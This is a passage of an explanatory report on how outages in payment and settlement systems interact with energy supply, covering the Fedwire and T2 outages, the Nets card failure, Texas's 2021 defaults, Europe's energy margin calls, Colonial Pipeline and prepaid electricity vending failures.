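If the central bank's whole settlement system stops, no bank can send or receive payments, so money doesn't build up at one bank as it can when only that bank has an outage. Balances stay where they were, payments wait in a queue, and banks can go back to using incoming money to fund outgoing payments when the system returns.

Fedwire stopped on 24 February 2021. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman said someone had mistakenly started an automated data-centre maintenance process during the business day instead of after hours, according to Banking Dive (2021). The error disrupted all 14 of the Federal Reserve's payment services, including the one for ordinary bank transfers. Staff noticed the problem at 11:15 a.m. Fedwire went down at about 12:40 p.m. and was working again by 3:15 p.m., according to central bank messages reported by the Associated Press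 (2021). Fedwire was carrying more than $3 trillion a day at the time, but it was not clear how many banks or companies the outage had affected, according to ABC 17 News' *The Federal Reserve suffers widespread disruption to payment services*.

The euro area's outage on 27 February 2025 was longer. It stopped both T2, the RTGS system, and T2S, which settles securities. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* traces the outage to storage hardware in which a critical component and its failover mechanism failed at the same time, something the vendor had never seen before.

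The report gives the outage as about 10 hours for T2 and 8 hours for T2S, but these figures appear to be swapped. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, recorded in *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) that the trouble began at 08:07 for T2S and 10:15 for T2. Both systems resumed at about 18:00, so the outage lasted nearly 10 hours for T2S and nearly 8 for T2.

Much of that time went on a wrong diagnosis, according to a Reuters reconstruction published by TimesLIVE, *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Technicians first suspected errors in the shared database. Switching to the second site would not have fixed such errors, because the copy there would have contained them too, so staff began searching the transactions for the mistake. They did not find the defective hardware until the afternoon. The switch to the backup began shortly before 16:00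 and finished at 17:15. A backup site protects against broken equipment but can reproduce corrupted data, so operators need to know which problem they have before they switch.

In the meantime, central banks opened an emergency channel for the most critical payments. Participants had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. The platform normally handles hundreds of thousands a day. The simultaneous loss of T2S made it harder for banks to move the securities they pledge when they borrow. Central bank lending, which would have rescued bank C in the ring, depends partly on those securities, so the outage interfered with one of the usual remedies for a shortage.

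Settlement continued until midnight, and staff worked into the early morning to clear most of the queue. Some payments still arrived too late for banks to process that Friday. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries or pensions late. A Dutch broker told Reuters that some clients had paid interest on loans that never reached them.

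The ECB's review produced 20 corrective actions, most of which were complete by the end of 2025. Despite the outage, T2 met its availability target for the year, with 99.8% against a required 99.7%, because the calculation spreads one lost working day over twelve months. The yearly average would be the same for dozens of short outages adding up to eight hours as for one eight-hour outage, though the short ones would be much less disruptive.

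Other incidents have been milder. On 24 November 2025, a fault delayed T2's deadline for payments between banks by 90 minutes and the start of the next day's settlement by more than three and a half hours. On 29 June and 6 July 2026, a single software update caused two short outages in the early hours, the second lasting about 40 minutes, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026). The second outage delayed payments in Danish kroner as well as euros, because Denmark now uses the same platform. Sharing a platform saves each country the cost of running its own, but one fault can then stop payments in both currencies.

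On 18 July 2024, a problem at a supplier outside the Bank of England delayed payments through CHAPS, the Bank's system for large and urgent sterling payments, including those for house purchases. Cards and ordinary transfers kept working, and the Bank expected the delayed payments to settle the same day.

### When cards stop

Nets, the company that processes most Danish card payments, had a serious failure on Saturday 19 July 2025. Most card payments failed between 19:13 and 22:03, according to *Robuste betalinger i Danmark* (2025), an analysis by Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank. Trade Treasury Payments' *Online chaos no longer virtual* reported that card payments also failed in Norway and Finland.

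The cause resembled that of the T2 outage. *Rare component failure caused service disruption*, Nets' summary of its incident report, explains that a component failed in equipment that a global vendor manages. Nets had a second card platform for such emergencies, but the fault's location prevented a quick switch to it. Nets had not seen this type of failure before either. Both operators had a duplicate system that they could not use for hours, so the existence of a backup is weak evidence of how quickly a service will return.

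The effects were immediate, and Trade Treasury Payments described disruption at toll stations and public events as well as at payment terminals. Payment Expert (2025) reported that some shops kept taking cards through offline authorisation, but many others did not know they could or had not set it up. Nets wrote that its offline option worked only for physical cards that combine the national Dankort scheme with an international brand, while the central bank described offline payment as possible with most physical cards.

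Neither version covered phone wallets such as Apple Pay, which accounted for almost 39% of card payments in Danish shops in the second quarter of 2025. The ordinary offline method does not work with them, so a customer without a physical card could not pay by card even in a well-prepared shop.

The number of instant transfers rose noticeably during the outage as many Danes switched to them, mainly through the phone app MobilePay, which does not use the card system. These transfers replaced only some of the missing card payments because many shops did not accept them. The failure also left some cardholders with incorrect transactions or money blocked in their accounts, which Nets had to sort out with the banks afterwards.

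Poor communication made things worse. Finanstilsynet, the Danish financial regulator, found in its *Redegørelse om påbud til Nets Denmark A/S om utilstrækkelige kommunikationsstrategi* that Nets' communication plans were inadequate for informing shops, other financial companies and the public in time. This matters for offline payment because a shopkeeper who thinks the shop's own terminal is broken has little reason to try another method.

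Nets had another outage in May 2026, but this time many supermarket customers did not notice, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's governor in *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026). By then, supermarkets and pharmacies had introduced an offline system that accepts physical cards and phone wallets for at least seven days. Other retailers can join, but the governor was still urging them to in June, so a similar failure would probably still hurt restaurants and public events.

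Criminals can cause card outages deliberately. In February 2026, BridgePay, an American processor, suffered a ransomware attack, in which intruders lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. An attack on one processor directly affects only the merchants that use it, so in a country with many processors some shops lose card payments while their neighbours can still take cards. But recovery can take longer than after a hardware fault, which may only require replacing a broken part. After an attack, the company has to find out what the intruders reached before it can trust its files and backups.

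### Late payments and lost sales

When a settlement system goes down, the payments in its queue are still owed. The bank has the instruction, the money stays in the sender's account, and the system completes the transfer when it restarts. In a card outage, the customer owes nothing unless the shop hands over the goods first. If a customer gives up on a purchase on Saturday evening, there is no sale to process on Monday.

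Card outages cause harm within seconds. Shops bear most of the cost, although some customers come back later, as they did after the Spanish blackout. Settlement outages take hours to harm anyone outside the financial system. Shops can keep taking cards in the meantime because authorisation does not wait for settlement.

The distinction weakens as a settlement outage gets longer. A pensioner with no savings may go without food if a payment comes a day late. Alistair Milne, a financial economist at Loughborough University, told Reuters that if the T2 outage had continued into the next day, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money the banks had not yet received. A bank that did so would be lending to its customers on the assumption that settlement would resume. If it did not, its customers' wages would be missing, and some of their card purchases would fail for lack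 of funds even though the card network was working.

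## How electricity companies depend on banks and settlement

Electricity companies can run out of cash even when every payment system is working, because the sums they must pay or deposit rise with the price of power. A cold week or a gas shortage can multiply those sums within days, and the companies then turn to their banks. In Texas in 2021, traders had deposited too little collateral, so the companies that had sold them power bore the losses when they didn't pay. In Europe in 2022, by contrast, traders had to deposit so much that governments feared healthy companies would fail for lack of cash.

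### How a forward sale reaches a bank

Generators sell much of their output months or years ahead so that they know what they will earn. They can do this by selling futures on an exchange, where the clearing house pays them even if the buyer defaults.

Most electricity companies deal with the clearing house through a clearing member, usually a large bank, which has to pay the clearing house on time even if its client has not paid. The money moves through a settlement bank, where the clearing house and its members hold accounts, or through the central bank's RTGS system, as in Spain.

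Margin has two parts. Initial margin is a deposit against the loss the clearing house might suffer while it finds someone to take over a defaulter's contracts. Variation margin is the daily loss on a contract, which the clearing house collects from the losing side and passes to the winning side. Traders post margin mostly in cash, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *Energy firms’ derivatives are financial stability risk, says ECB*.

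### One margin call

Suppose a generator sells one terawatt-hour, or one million megawatt-hours (MWh), for delivery next winter at €100 per MWh. A 500-megawatt power station would have to run at full output for 83 days to produce that much electricity. The sale fixes the generator's revenue at €100 million.

A gas shortage then pushes the price for the same winter to €400. The generator sold at €100, so its contract shows a loss of €300 per MWh, or €300 million in total. The clearing house collects this loss in cash as the price rises, so the generator must pay another €1 million for each €1 increase, usually by the next day.

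| Stage | Price per MWh | Margin | Sale of the power | Cash so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator sells forward | €100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price jumps | €400 | −€300m | 0 | −€300m |
| Generator delivers | €400 | 0 | +€400m | +€100m |

The generator ends up with the €100 million it expected. If the price had fallen back to €150 before winter, the clearing house would have returned €250 million, the power would have sold for €150 million, and the total would again have been €100 million. But between the price jump and delivery, the generator has paid out €300 million and has no power to sell yet.

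Initial margin widens the gap. If this deposit is 10% of the contract's value, it rises from €10 million to €40 million with the price, and clearing houses generally raise the percentage when prices swing more. The generator now needs another €330 million. It could afford to borrow that for six months at 5%, which would cost about €8 million, but it would struggle to find a bank that will lend €330 million by the next day to a company that had expected to earn €100 million.

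The bank also has to consider whether the power station will run. If it breaks down before winter, the generator has nothing to sell at €400, and the €300 million becomes a real loss. A margin call on a company that has sold its own future output is mostly a cash problem, but the lender takes on some risk of a breakdown. A trader with no power station has no output to offset the loss. The size of the call depends only on the position and the price, so it is the same whether a person or an AI agent built the position.

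The clearing house passes the €300 million to the buyers, perhaps electricity suppliers, who will need it when they pay €400 for their power in the winter. Their banks could lend it back to the generator in the meantime, but banks become cautious about lending to energy companies when energy prices are jumping.

A generator can avoid margin calls by selling privately to a supplier, without a clearing house. It then needs no cash when the price rises, but it carries the default risk itself, and loses the contract if the price falls and the supplier fails. *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets* (Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues, ECB, 2022) describes the large margin calls that energy firms faced from March 2022 and the credit risk that passes to lenders when firms borrow to meet them.

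### Credit limits in Texas

Companies that buy power for the next day or the next few minutes also run up debts. ERCOT collects from the buyers and pays the sellers, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Make (Whole) A Minute* (2021) calls it a clearinghouse for that reason. But ERCOT does not guarantee full payment, so if a buyer defaults and its collateral doesn't cover the debt, the sellers receive less.

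Credit limits are meant to prevent this. Under ERCOT's *Section 16* (2024), the credit chapter of the Texas market rules, ERCOT calculates how much each trader might owe and sends it a new day-ahead credit limit every day. It warns a trader whose potential debt reaches 90% of its security and may suspend one that reaches 100%. A trader with too little security has until the afternoon of the second banking day after ERCOT's notice to provide more. Until it does, ERCOT can reject its bids and hold back any money due to it. ERCOT may also warn the suppliers and power stations that trade through that company that they might need another.

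Some large, creditworthy companies can trade partly without security. For organised American power markets other than the Texan one, federal rules in the eCFR cap this unsecured credit at $50 million per company or corporate family. The rules also limit billing periods to seven days and require payment within seven days after that, which keeps the debts small. Most of the Texan market is outside federal jurisdiction, but it had the same $50 million cap in 2021.

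### Texas, February 2021

Winter storm Uri knocked out many Texan power stations in February 2021, and for several days demand exceeded supply. ERCOT cut off customers to protect the grid. On 15 and 16 February the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, ordered ERCOT to set wholesale prices at their highest level to reflect the scarcity. Companies that had not already secured enough power had to buy the rest at that price.

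Brazos Electric, a cooperative that provided power for more than 1.5 million customers, received a bill of over $2.1 billion for seven days, according to Power Magazine. That is about $1,400 per customer. Brazos filed for bankruptcy on 1 March, nine days after the official emergency period ended. In its court filing, Brazos said it had been financially stable at the start of February.

ERCOT estimated in April 2021 that it was $2.99 billion short, according to Mayer Brown's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout* (2021). Brazos owed $1.89 billion of that. Rayburn, another cooperative, paid $637.3 million a year after the storm (Reorg, 2022). Other defaulters still owed about $375 million in late 2022, according to an ERCOT question-and-answer log (2022). These debts total about $2.9 billion, so a handful of companies accounted for nearly the whole shortfall.

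ERCOT's rules let it recover unpaid debts by charging the other companies in the market, a process called default uplift, but only up to $2.5 million a month. The limit protects those companies from a sudden bill, but at that rate recovering $2.99 billion would have taken almost 100 years.

Texas therefore arranged a loan to pay sellers sooner. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Draft Debt Obligation Order*, ERCOT could borrow up to $800 million, initially from the state's savings fund, and collect the repayments from nearly all wholesale traders over up to 30 years. ERCOT confirms that the regulator approved the order in 2021. Right after the storm, ERCOT had filled the gap with money from its auctions of congestion rights, which are contracts that protect traders against the cost of overloaded power lines. The loan replaced part of that money and covered most of the smaller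 defaults. ERCOT paid out from the loan in November 2021, nine months after the storm.

The second loan went to electricity suppliers that had paid, or still had to pay, extraordinary charges for reserves and scarcity during the storm. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Debt Obligation Order* spread up to $2.1 billion of those charges over as long as 30 years. State lawmakers said they aimed to ease the suppliers' cash problems and reduce the risk of further defaults. A default can spread through a power market because the surviving companies pay part of the failed company's debt, and some of them may then fail too.

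Brazos contested its bill, arguing that the regulator's pricing orders accounted for at least $1.1 billion of it. The case went to trial in February 2022 before both sides agreed to mediation, and the court approved a settlement that November. Brazos agreed to pay $1.89 billion, partly by selling gas-fired power stations with a capacity of nearly 2,200 megawatts, according to S&P Global (2022).

The 755 companies that Brazos had left short could choose to recover about 65% of their share of the debt over 12 years, most of it at the start, or 100% over 30 years, according to *Declaration of Sean Taylor in Support of ERCOT Settlement* (2022), by ERCOT's chief financial officer. Recovering the debt through default uplift would have taken about 63 years.

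At an interest rate of 5%, the full amount paid over 30 years has a present value of about 48 cents on the dollar. The 65% option is worth more, at a little over 60 cents, because 43 cents came immediately. The trading company Macquarie Energy objected that, given the delay, the settlement fell short of full repayment. ERCOT replied that no seller would get less than the full nominal sum unless it chose to.

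Brazos made its first payment, about $1.15 billion, on 15 December 2022, according to an ERCOT notice (2022). Of this, $599.7 million went to replace the auction money and reduce the state loan. The rest went toward repaying sellers, 22 months after they had delivered the power.

Rayburn's members, four local cooperatives with about 229,000 meters between them, chose to borrow and agreed to charge their customers for the loan, at nearly $2,800 per meter. Households would have paid for the storm either way, but borrowing let Rayburn avoid bankruptcy and pay its creditors within a year.

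Some of the companies that defaulted had been trading on unsecured credit. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2022) describes a proposal to cut the maximum unsecured credit from $50 million to $30 million per company. A lower cap would reduce the loss from any one large default, but it would not have changed much in 2021, when Brazos alone owed nearly 40 times the old limit. Prices rose so fast that collateral based on earlier trading could not cover the debt.

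The blackouts in Texas led to the financial failures, not the reverse. The power shortage raised prices, and the resulting bills bankrupted Brazos.

### Europe in 2022 and 2026

As gas and power prices soared in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, European energy companies struggled to find the extra cash they needed for margin to guarantee their trades. Bloomberg's *UK, BOE Set Up £40 Billion Liquidity Fund for Energy Traders* described firms as "crying out for help". In early September, Finland and Sweden announced guarantees and loans for their power companies, and Switzerland opened a credit line for Axpo, one of its largest power companies.

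Britain followed on 8 September, when the Bank of England (2022) and the Treasury announced the Energy Markets Financing Scheme for energy firms facing "extraordinary liquidity requirements". The Treasury would guarantee 100% of the additional loans that commercial banks made to these firms, up to £40 billion in total, according to the Bank of England's *Update on the Energy Markets Financing Scheme* (2022). In the worked example, the generator would still borrow its €330 million from a bank, but the bank would no longer lose money if the power station broke down.

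The scheme opened on 17 October 2022 and closed on 27 January 2023 without a single application, according to the Bank of England's *Energy Markets Financing Scheme (EMFS)*. The Bank noted that wholesale gas prices had fallen markedly since the launch, which reduced margin calls. The guarantee may also have helped even though no one used it, because banks lend more readily to a company that can turn to the state if things get worse. Or the terms may have put companies off, since the Treasury and the Bank changed them in December after feedback. The lack of applications is consistent with all three explanations, so it is weak evidence that Britain overreacted.

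War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushing up oil and gas prices. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* described the market adjustments as widespread but "orderly so far". Its warnings about margin calls concerned investment funds, hedge funds and other non-banks, whereas in 2022 the ECB had singled out energy firms. Governments had also provided relatively limited support in response to energy prices.

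Energy traders also came under pressure. The ECB warned in May that Europe's dependence on imported fuel and its fragmented energy networks could make regional gas and power prices more volatile, adding to the strain on companies that hedge (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB warns fragmented energy markets risk fuelling derivatives volatility*). The first three months of the war brought nothing like the emergency guarantees of September 2022, but another jump in prices could cause the same cash shortage again.

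### Why the lights stay on when payments stop

A missed payment does not switch off a power station, because grid operators dispatch power and use reserves without waiting for payment. Under ERCOT's current published timetable, the first bill for real-time power used in Texas on Monday 15 February 2021 would have been due on Wednesday 24 February, four days after the emergency period ended. British companies would have had about a month to pay.

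Market operators can also relax the deadlines. ERCOT counts a payment as made only when the money reaches its own bank account, so a company with plenty of money can be late because its bank's systems have failed. ERCOT may excuse the company if it shows that the failure was outside its control. If ERCOT's own computers fail, it can estimate traders' credit limits or use the last ones available. ERCOT's *Section 9* (2024) allows its board to stop issuing settlement statements in unusual circumstances. A settlement outage of several hours, like the euro area's in February 2025, would probably cause late payments and a lot of paperwork, but no loss of power.

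Futures allow less delay in payment, because clearing houses collect margin daily. If a generator misses a payment, its clearing member may have to cover it, and may close the generator's contracts if the money does not arrive. The generator then loses its price protection, but it can still produce electricity and sell it at the current price.

#### Running a grid without a market

A grid can operate for days after its market stops working, as Australia's did in June 2022. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) describes how the eastern states ran short of available generation in a cold month with high fuel prices, broken-down plants and little wind or solar power. After a week of very high prices, the rules automatically cap the price at A$300 per MWh. The cap took effect in Queensland on 12 June and in three more regions the next day.

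Some generators' costs were so high that selling at A$300 was hardly worthwhile, so they offered less power. AEMO then directed plants to be available. At the peak on 14 and 15 June, its directions covered close to 5 gigawatts, and it issued 483 notices connected with directions over the whole episode. Without such measures it would have had to cut off customers, because forecast shortfalls reached about a third of winter peak demand.

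The large number of manual orders made the pricing software fail repeatedly. This software matches supply and demand, and when it can't find a solution that satisfies every limit, staff work out the price by hand. That normally happens in one or two five-minute intervals a year, but in three days in June it happened in around 200. AEMO concluded that it could no longer run the market according to its rules and suspended it at about 2 p.m. on 15 June.

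From then on, AEMO paid generators according to a price schedule it had published in advance and updated weekly. Control-room staff looked 24 hours ahead to decide which plants should be available. AEMO lifted the suspension on 24 June, once more plants had returned and it had run market pricing successfully for a day. It never had to cut off customers without their agreement, although the grid came close. On 13 June one line between states carried more than its secure limit for about an hour.

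Under the arrangement, generators and others claimed about A$114 million in compensation, and emergency reserves cost about A$80 million more, according to AEMO's *NEM suspension costs lower than expected*. A year later, AEMO was still publishing updates on how it would recover the money, mainly from electricity retailers (*June 2022 NEM Events*, 2023).

The Australian episode is only partial evidence about a payment failure, because payments had not failed. It does show that instructions to power stations can replace prices for more than a week, and that money can affect the power supply quickly. Generators began changing their offers on 10 June, before the cap took effect. Generators need reasonable cause for conduct that forces AEMO to issue directions, so the Australian Energy Regulator later interviewed them about reports that they had withdrawn capacity. If generators doubted they would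 be paid, some might hold back capacity in the same way, long before they ran out of money.

#### How long it could last

Gas-fired power stations are the most exposed to payment problems because most of them buy gas as they need it. A grid operator can order a station to run, but it cannot order a gas supplier to keep delivering on credit. Coal plants usually have a stockpile, nuclear plants hold enough fuel for months, and wind, solar and hydroelectric plants buy no fuel.

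A 500-megawatt gas plant running at 50% efficiency burns 24,000 MWh of gas a day. At €30 per MWh, that costs €720,000. If its customers pay after 29 days, the plant is always waiting to recover about €21 million of fuel costs, and a ten-day stoppage of payments adds about €7 million. A large company could cover that from its own cash or an existing credit line. A small one might not be able to, and no company can draw on a credit line if the bank that provides it cannot send money.

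How gas suppliers react to missed payments depends on why the payments stopped. In a general settlement outage, nobody can pay but the debts remain valid, so a supplier would gain little by cutting off a good customer. If one trader looks likely to go bankrupt, its suppliers will probably demand cash in advance, which speeds its failure. A short outage is therefore less dangerous to the power supply than a longer one that makes companies doubt one another's credit.

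Small electricity suppliers, and traders that own no power stations, would probably fail first because they hold little cash. Suppliers must also buy power before their customers pay for it, so a problem with household billing can leave them short of money too. These failures do not remove any generation, but they leave the remaining companies with a share of the debts and force the failed suppliers' customers to move to another supplier.

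The experience in Texas suggests that a grid can keep running for a long time while sellers receive only part of their money. Some sellers waited nine months for the first state loan and others almost two years for money from Brazos, and the state had no more rolling blackouts in that time. But most buyers in Texas were paying and the banks were working normally. If nobody could pay, freezing the bills would help buyers but leave generators without money for fuel. Gas plants might then have trouble within a few weeks unless a government guaranteed their fuel purchases or a central bank found another way to get money to them.

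## How a billing or retail payment failure can cut off energy

A wholesale payment failure can last weeks before a generator runs short of fuel, but a retail payment failure can cut off customers within hours. A prepaid electricity meter switches a home off when its credit runs out, so a household that cannot buy credit loses power even when the grid is working. An energy company that cannot work out whom to charge might also stop delivering. Recovery after a storm also depends on being able to pay for generator fuel and repair crews.

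### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from 29 refineries on the US Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. It moves about 100 million gallons on a normal day, nearly half of the fuel the East Coast uses. In May 2021 criminals locked its office computers with ransomware, and the company shut the entire pipeline for more than five days. The evidence is mixed on whether it did so because it could not send out bills, which is how many people remember the shutdown.

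The chief executive, Joseph Blount, gave a different reason under oath. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), he said an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, and a control-room supervisor ordered a halt to keep the malware out of the pipeline's operational technology. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles had stopped. Blount's written testimony does not mention billing, and no senator raised it at the hearing.

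CNN had reported otherwise a few weeks earlier. Three people briefed on the matter said Colonial stopped because the attack had compromised its billing system and it feared it could not tell how much to charge, according to KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline reportedly did pay ransom to cyber hackers*. A company spokesperson told CNN that Colonial had taken systems offline to contain the threat, and neither confirmed nor denied the concern about payment. Sources also told the journalist Kim Zetter that losing an automated ticketing system used for billing could delay the restart, according to The Stack's *Major US pipeline shut down by ransomware*.

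The concern would make sense for a company like Colonial, which carries only other companies' fuel and delivers it to about 260 points. Without a record of who put in what and who took it out, Colonial could not charge for the service or settle a dispute over missing fuel.

US officials mostly supported the company's account. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI wrote that Colonial had disconnected its control systems to protect them, according to *Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack Highlights Need for Better Federal and Private-Sector Preparedness*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By 12 May there was no sign that the attackers had reached those systems. A White House cyber official also said Colonial had acted to protect the systems, but called this only part of the explanation, S&P Global reported. E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked* said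 Colonial had still not explained why an attack on office computers endangered the control systems enough to justify stopping the pipeline.

The timing supports the company's version. The supervisor ordered the shutdown within about an hour of the attack's discovery, when nobody knew how far it had spread, so concern about billing is unlikely to have driven the decision. The restart is also evidence against the billing explanation. On 8 June Blount told senators that seven finance systems would come back that week for the first time since the attack, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022). Fuel had been flowing for nearly four weeks by then, so Colonial could deliver without at least part of its finance software.

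However, Blount did not name the seven systems, and they may not have included the ticketing system. He also said staff spent the first week restoring the office systems they needed for a safe restart. Billing problems probably did not cause the shutdown, but they may have prolonged it.

Colonial would normally have moved roughly 550 million gallons during the shutdown. According to one senator, nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers were panic buying. The government let lorry drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads of fuel, and Colonial ran small sections of the pipeline by hand. Its managers decided that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole system manually. Many of the workers who knew how to run it manually had retired.

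The federal pipeline safety regulator later proposed a $986,400 penalty, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*. The regulator alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this failure had worsened the national effects.

A broken billing system is less dangerous for an electricity supplier than for a pipeline. Power keeps flowing and meters keep recording usage, so the supplier can send bills late, although it may run short of cash in the meantime. A pipeline can also deliver now and charge later if it keeps its delivery records outside the billing system. If it doesn't, a billing failure could in principle halt fuel deliveries across a region for days. The Colonial shutdown shows how large the effects would be, but it is weak evidence that a billing failure alone would cause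 them.

### Prepaid meters

The link between payment and supply is much clearer with prepaid electricity. In South Africa and many other countries, a customer pays at a shop, in a banking app or by mobile money. The seller sends the meter's number and the amount to the electricity company's vending system, which returns a code, or token, that works only on that meter. The customer types the token into a keypad, and the meter adds the units and cuts the supply when they run out.

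A prepaid meter works offline while it has credit, so an outage in the vending system does not affect a household until its credit runs out. The household then needs a code that only the vending system can produce. Paying in cash works only if an office can still reach that system.

Some utilities, including many in the United States, keep each customer's balance on a central computer instead and switch the meter off remotely. They can protect all customers during a payment outage by suspending disconnections. But a fault in the central computer could also disconnect customers who have paid.

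#### Documented outages

Durban, in South Africa, has had several failures in its prepaid electricity sales. In November 2022 a network fault stopped sales even at most of the city's own service centres, leaving one office that took only cash, according to IOL's *eThekwini prepaid electricity tokens only available for cash purchase at the electricity* (2022). The Citizen's *Interruption in prepaid electricity token purchases causes disruption in Durban* (2024) reported that another fault stopped sales at shops and kiosks across the city from early in the week in July 2024. The Citizen's *KZN prepaid glitch leaves thousands without electricity*, which appears to describe the same fault, reported that it affected thousands of people. Only some municipal sales points were working again by Friday morning.

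A third Durban outage began on a weekend, when an internet provider's fault cut off banking apps, shops and mobile sellers. The city sent customers to six service centres. In *Prepaid power vending system still down in eThekwini*, Maphumulo interviewed a mother queuing at one of them on Monday morning, who had been without power since Sunday night and had struggled to get her children ready for school. The city reported another disruption, this time intermittent, in October 2025 (eThekwini Municipality, *Third Party Prepaid Electricity Purchases Disrupted*, 2025).

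Failures elsewhere have lasted longer or covered a wider area. In Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, the vending system had worked only intermittently for four days by 29 November 2023, affecting thousands of customers, according to IOL's *Technical glitches affect prepaid electricity customers in Tshwane* (2023). Selane's *Eskom prepaid system back online after outage* reports that Eskom, South Africa's national power company, restored its system after weeks of nationwide disruption, but many customers said they still could not buy electricity.

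In Zimbabwe, every mobile money service, banking app, supermarket till and online channel stopped selling electricity tokens on 23 March 2026, according to The Observer Zimbabwe's *No tokens online* (2026). The power company directed customers to its offices. It did not give a cause or say when the fault would be repaired.

In July 2026, a system malfunction left many prepaid customers of a rural electricity cooperative in Kentucky unable to pay, and they rushed to its office on the Monday morning, according to *Power outage leaves prepaid customers scrambling at rural electric cooperative* (Searcy, 2026).

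In most of these cases the banks and card networks were working, and the fault was in the vending system or its connection to the sellers. A failure of the banks or card networks would also stop customers who pay electronically from buying energy, but those with cash could still buy it from a shop.

One fault can also affect every meter that uses the same standard. The Western Cape Provincial Treasury's *Electricity & water crises* (2024) warned that the system issuing South Africa's tokens would run out of unique numbers on 24 November 2024. Each prepaid meter needed a reset code before then, or its owner would be unable to load new credit.

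#### How many homes would lose power

News reports usually give the number of people who could not buy tokens. Fewer people lost power, because many still had credit. How quickly homes run out depends on how often people buy. If purchases are spread evenly, nobody cuts back on electricity and nobody can buy from an office, the share of homes without power would be as follows.

| Length of outage | Homes that buy every 2 days | Homes that buy weekly | Homes that buy monthly | Weekly buyers with 2 days' emergency credit |
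|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| 3 days | 100% | 43% | 10% | 14% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 23% | 71% |

People with little money tend to buy small amounts of energy often, so they lose power first when payments fail. Many would use less to make their credit last, which would delay the cutoff but leave them without heating or hot water.

Service centres can replace only some of the missing sales. If 100,000 homes each buy one token a week, about 14,000 need to buy on an average day. Six offices with five counters each, making one sale every two minutes for eight hours, could serve 7,200 homes a day.

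#### Protection for prepaid customers

Emergency credit is the most useful protection. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, requires suppliers to offer it to prepayment customers whose balance runs low, and customers repay it later. Suppliers must also offer credit that keeps the power on at set times, usually overnight and at weekends. Emergency credit of £10 would last a typical home without electric heating about four days. It helps less if the customer has already used it when the payment outage begins, which is most likely in the poorest homes.

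Bans on disconnection help much less. British suppliers, for example, may not disconnect some pensioners' households for debt in winter. These rules limit a company's decision to cut someone off, but a prepaid meter cuts the supply automatically when its credit runs out.

A vending outage could therefore leave tens of thousands of homes in one city without power within a few days, and far more if it affected a national system. The outage would not threaten the grid. If 43,000 homes that each normally draw half a kilowatt lost power, demand would fall by about 21 megawatts, far less than the output of one large power station.

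### Paying for fuel and repairs in an emergency

Unpaid bills have stopped emergency repairs, but there is little evidence that a failure of cards or bank transfers ever has. In November 2017 Whitefish Energy, a contractor rebuilding Puerto Rico's power lines after Hurricane Maria, suspended work and said the island's power company owed it more than $83 million. The power company was already bankrupt and was withholding payment in a dispute involving one of Whitefish's subcontractors. This was a failure of credit and trust, since the banks could have made the transfer.

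When generators run short of fuel, it is hard to separate a lack of money from other causes. Card spending at Spanish petrol stations fell sharply during the Iberian blackout, but a station without electricity usually cannot pump fuel either. Blount told senators that his main concern on the first day of the Colonial shutdown was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services. Being able to pay would not have helped those services if their suppliers had run out.

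Large users of backup fuel, such as hospitals and data centres, can arrange to be invoiced after delivery, so a banking outage of a few days only delays their payment. A small shop that fills cans at a petrol station has to pay at the time, with cash or a working card.

Repair crews also work mostly on credit. American electricity companies lend one another line workers under standing agreements, and the company that receives the help pays the costs afterwards. After a major disaster, the federal government normally reimburses publicly owned and cooperative utilities for at least 75% of eligible costs. Reimbursement can take months or years, so a small utility may have to borrow in the meantime.

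Daily expenses are more exposed to a card outage. Suppose 1,000 visiting workers each spend $200 a day on hotel rooms, meals and vehicle fuel. The $200,000 total is small for a large utility, but it is spread across thousands of purchases, many of them made by card. Utilities can reduce the problem by booking hotels on account and bringing their own fuel tankers.

A payment outage would therefore probably delay refuelling or repairs at individual sites by hours, or perhaps a day or two. The delay could be much longer if contractors doubted that a utility could ever pay them, as happened in Puerto Rico. A working payment system would not solve that problem.

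## Telecoms, cloud services and data centres that both systems rely on

Power companies and payment firms buy many of the same services, so a fault at one supplier can disrupt both at once. Such common-cause failures have so far hurt payments much more than electricity, mainly because the two industries use the suppliers for different things. Four large supplier outages between 2022 and 2026 each stopped some payments, but none caused a power cut.

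| Shared supplier | What banks and card firms use it for | What grid companies use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile and fixed telecoms | Card authorisation, banking apps, cash machines | Contact with repair crews, smart meter readings, links to some smaller power stations |
| Cloud computing | Apps, fraud checks, some customer accounts | Forecasts, billing, customer websites |
| Widely installed software | Office computers, servers, shop tills | Office computers, some control-room machines |
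| Satellite time signals | Time stamps on trades, synchronised networks | Comparing measurements from distant places at the same instant |

Most card purchases depend on public telecoms networks, as Spain's shops discovered when phone networks came back later than the electricity. Grid companies usually run their most important control links over private networks, often on optical fibre strung along their own power lines.

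### One phone company and a national debit network

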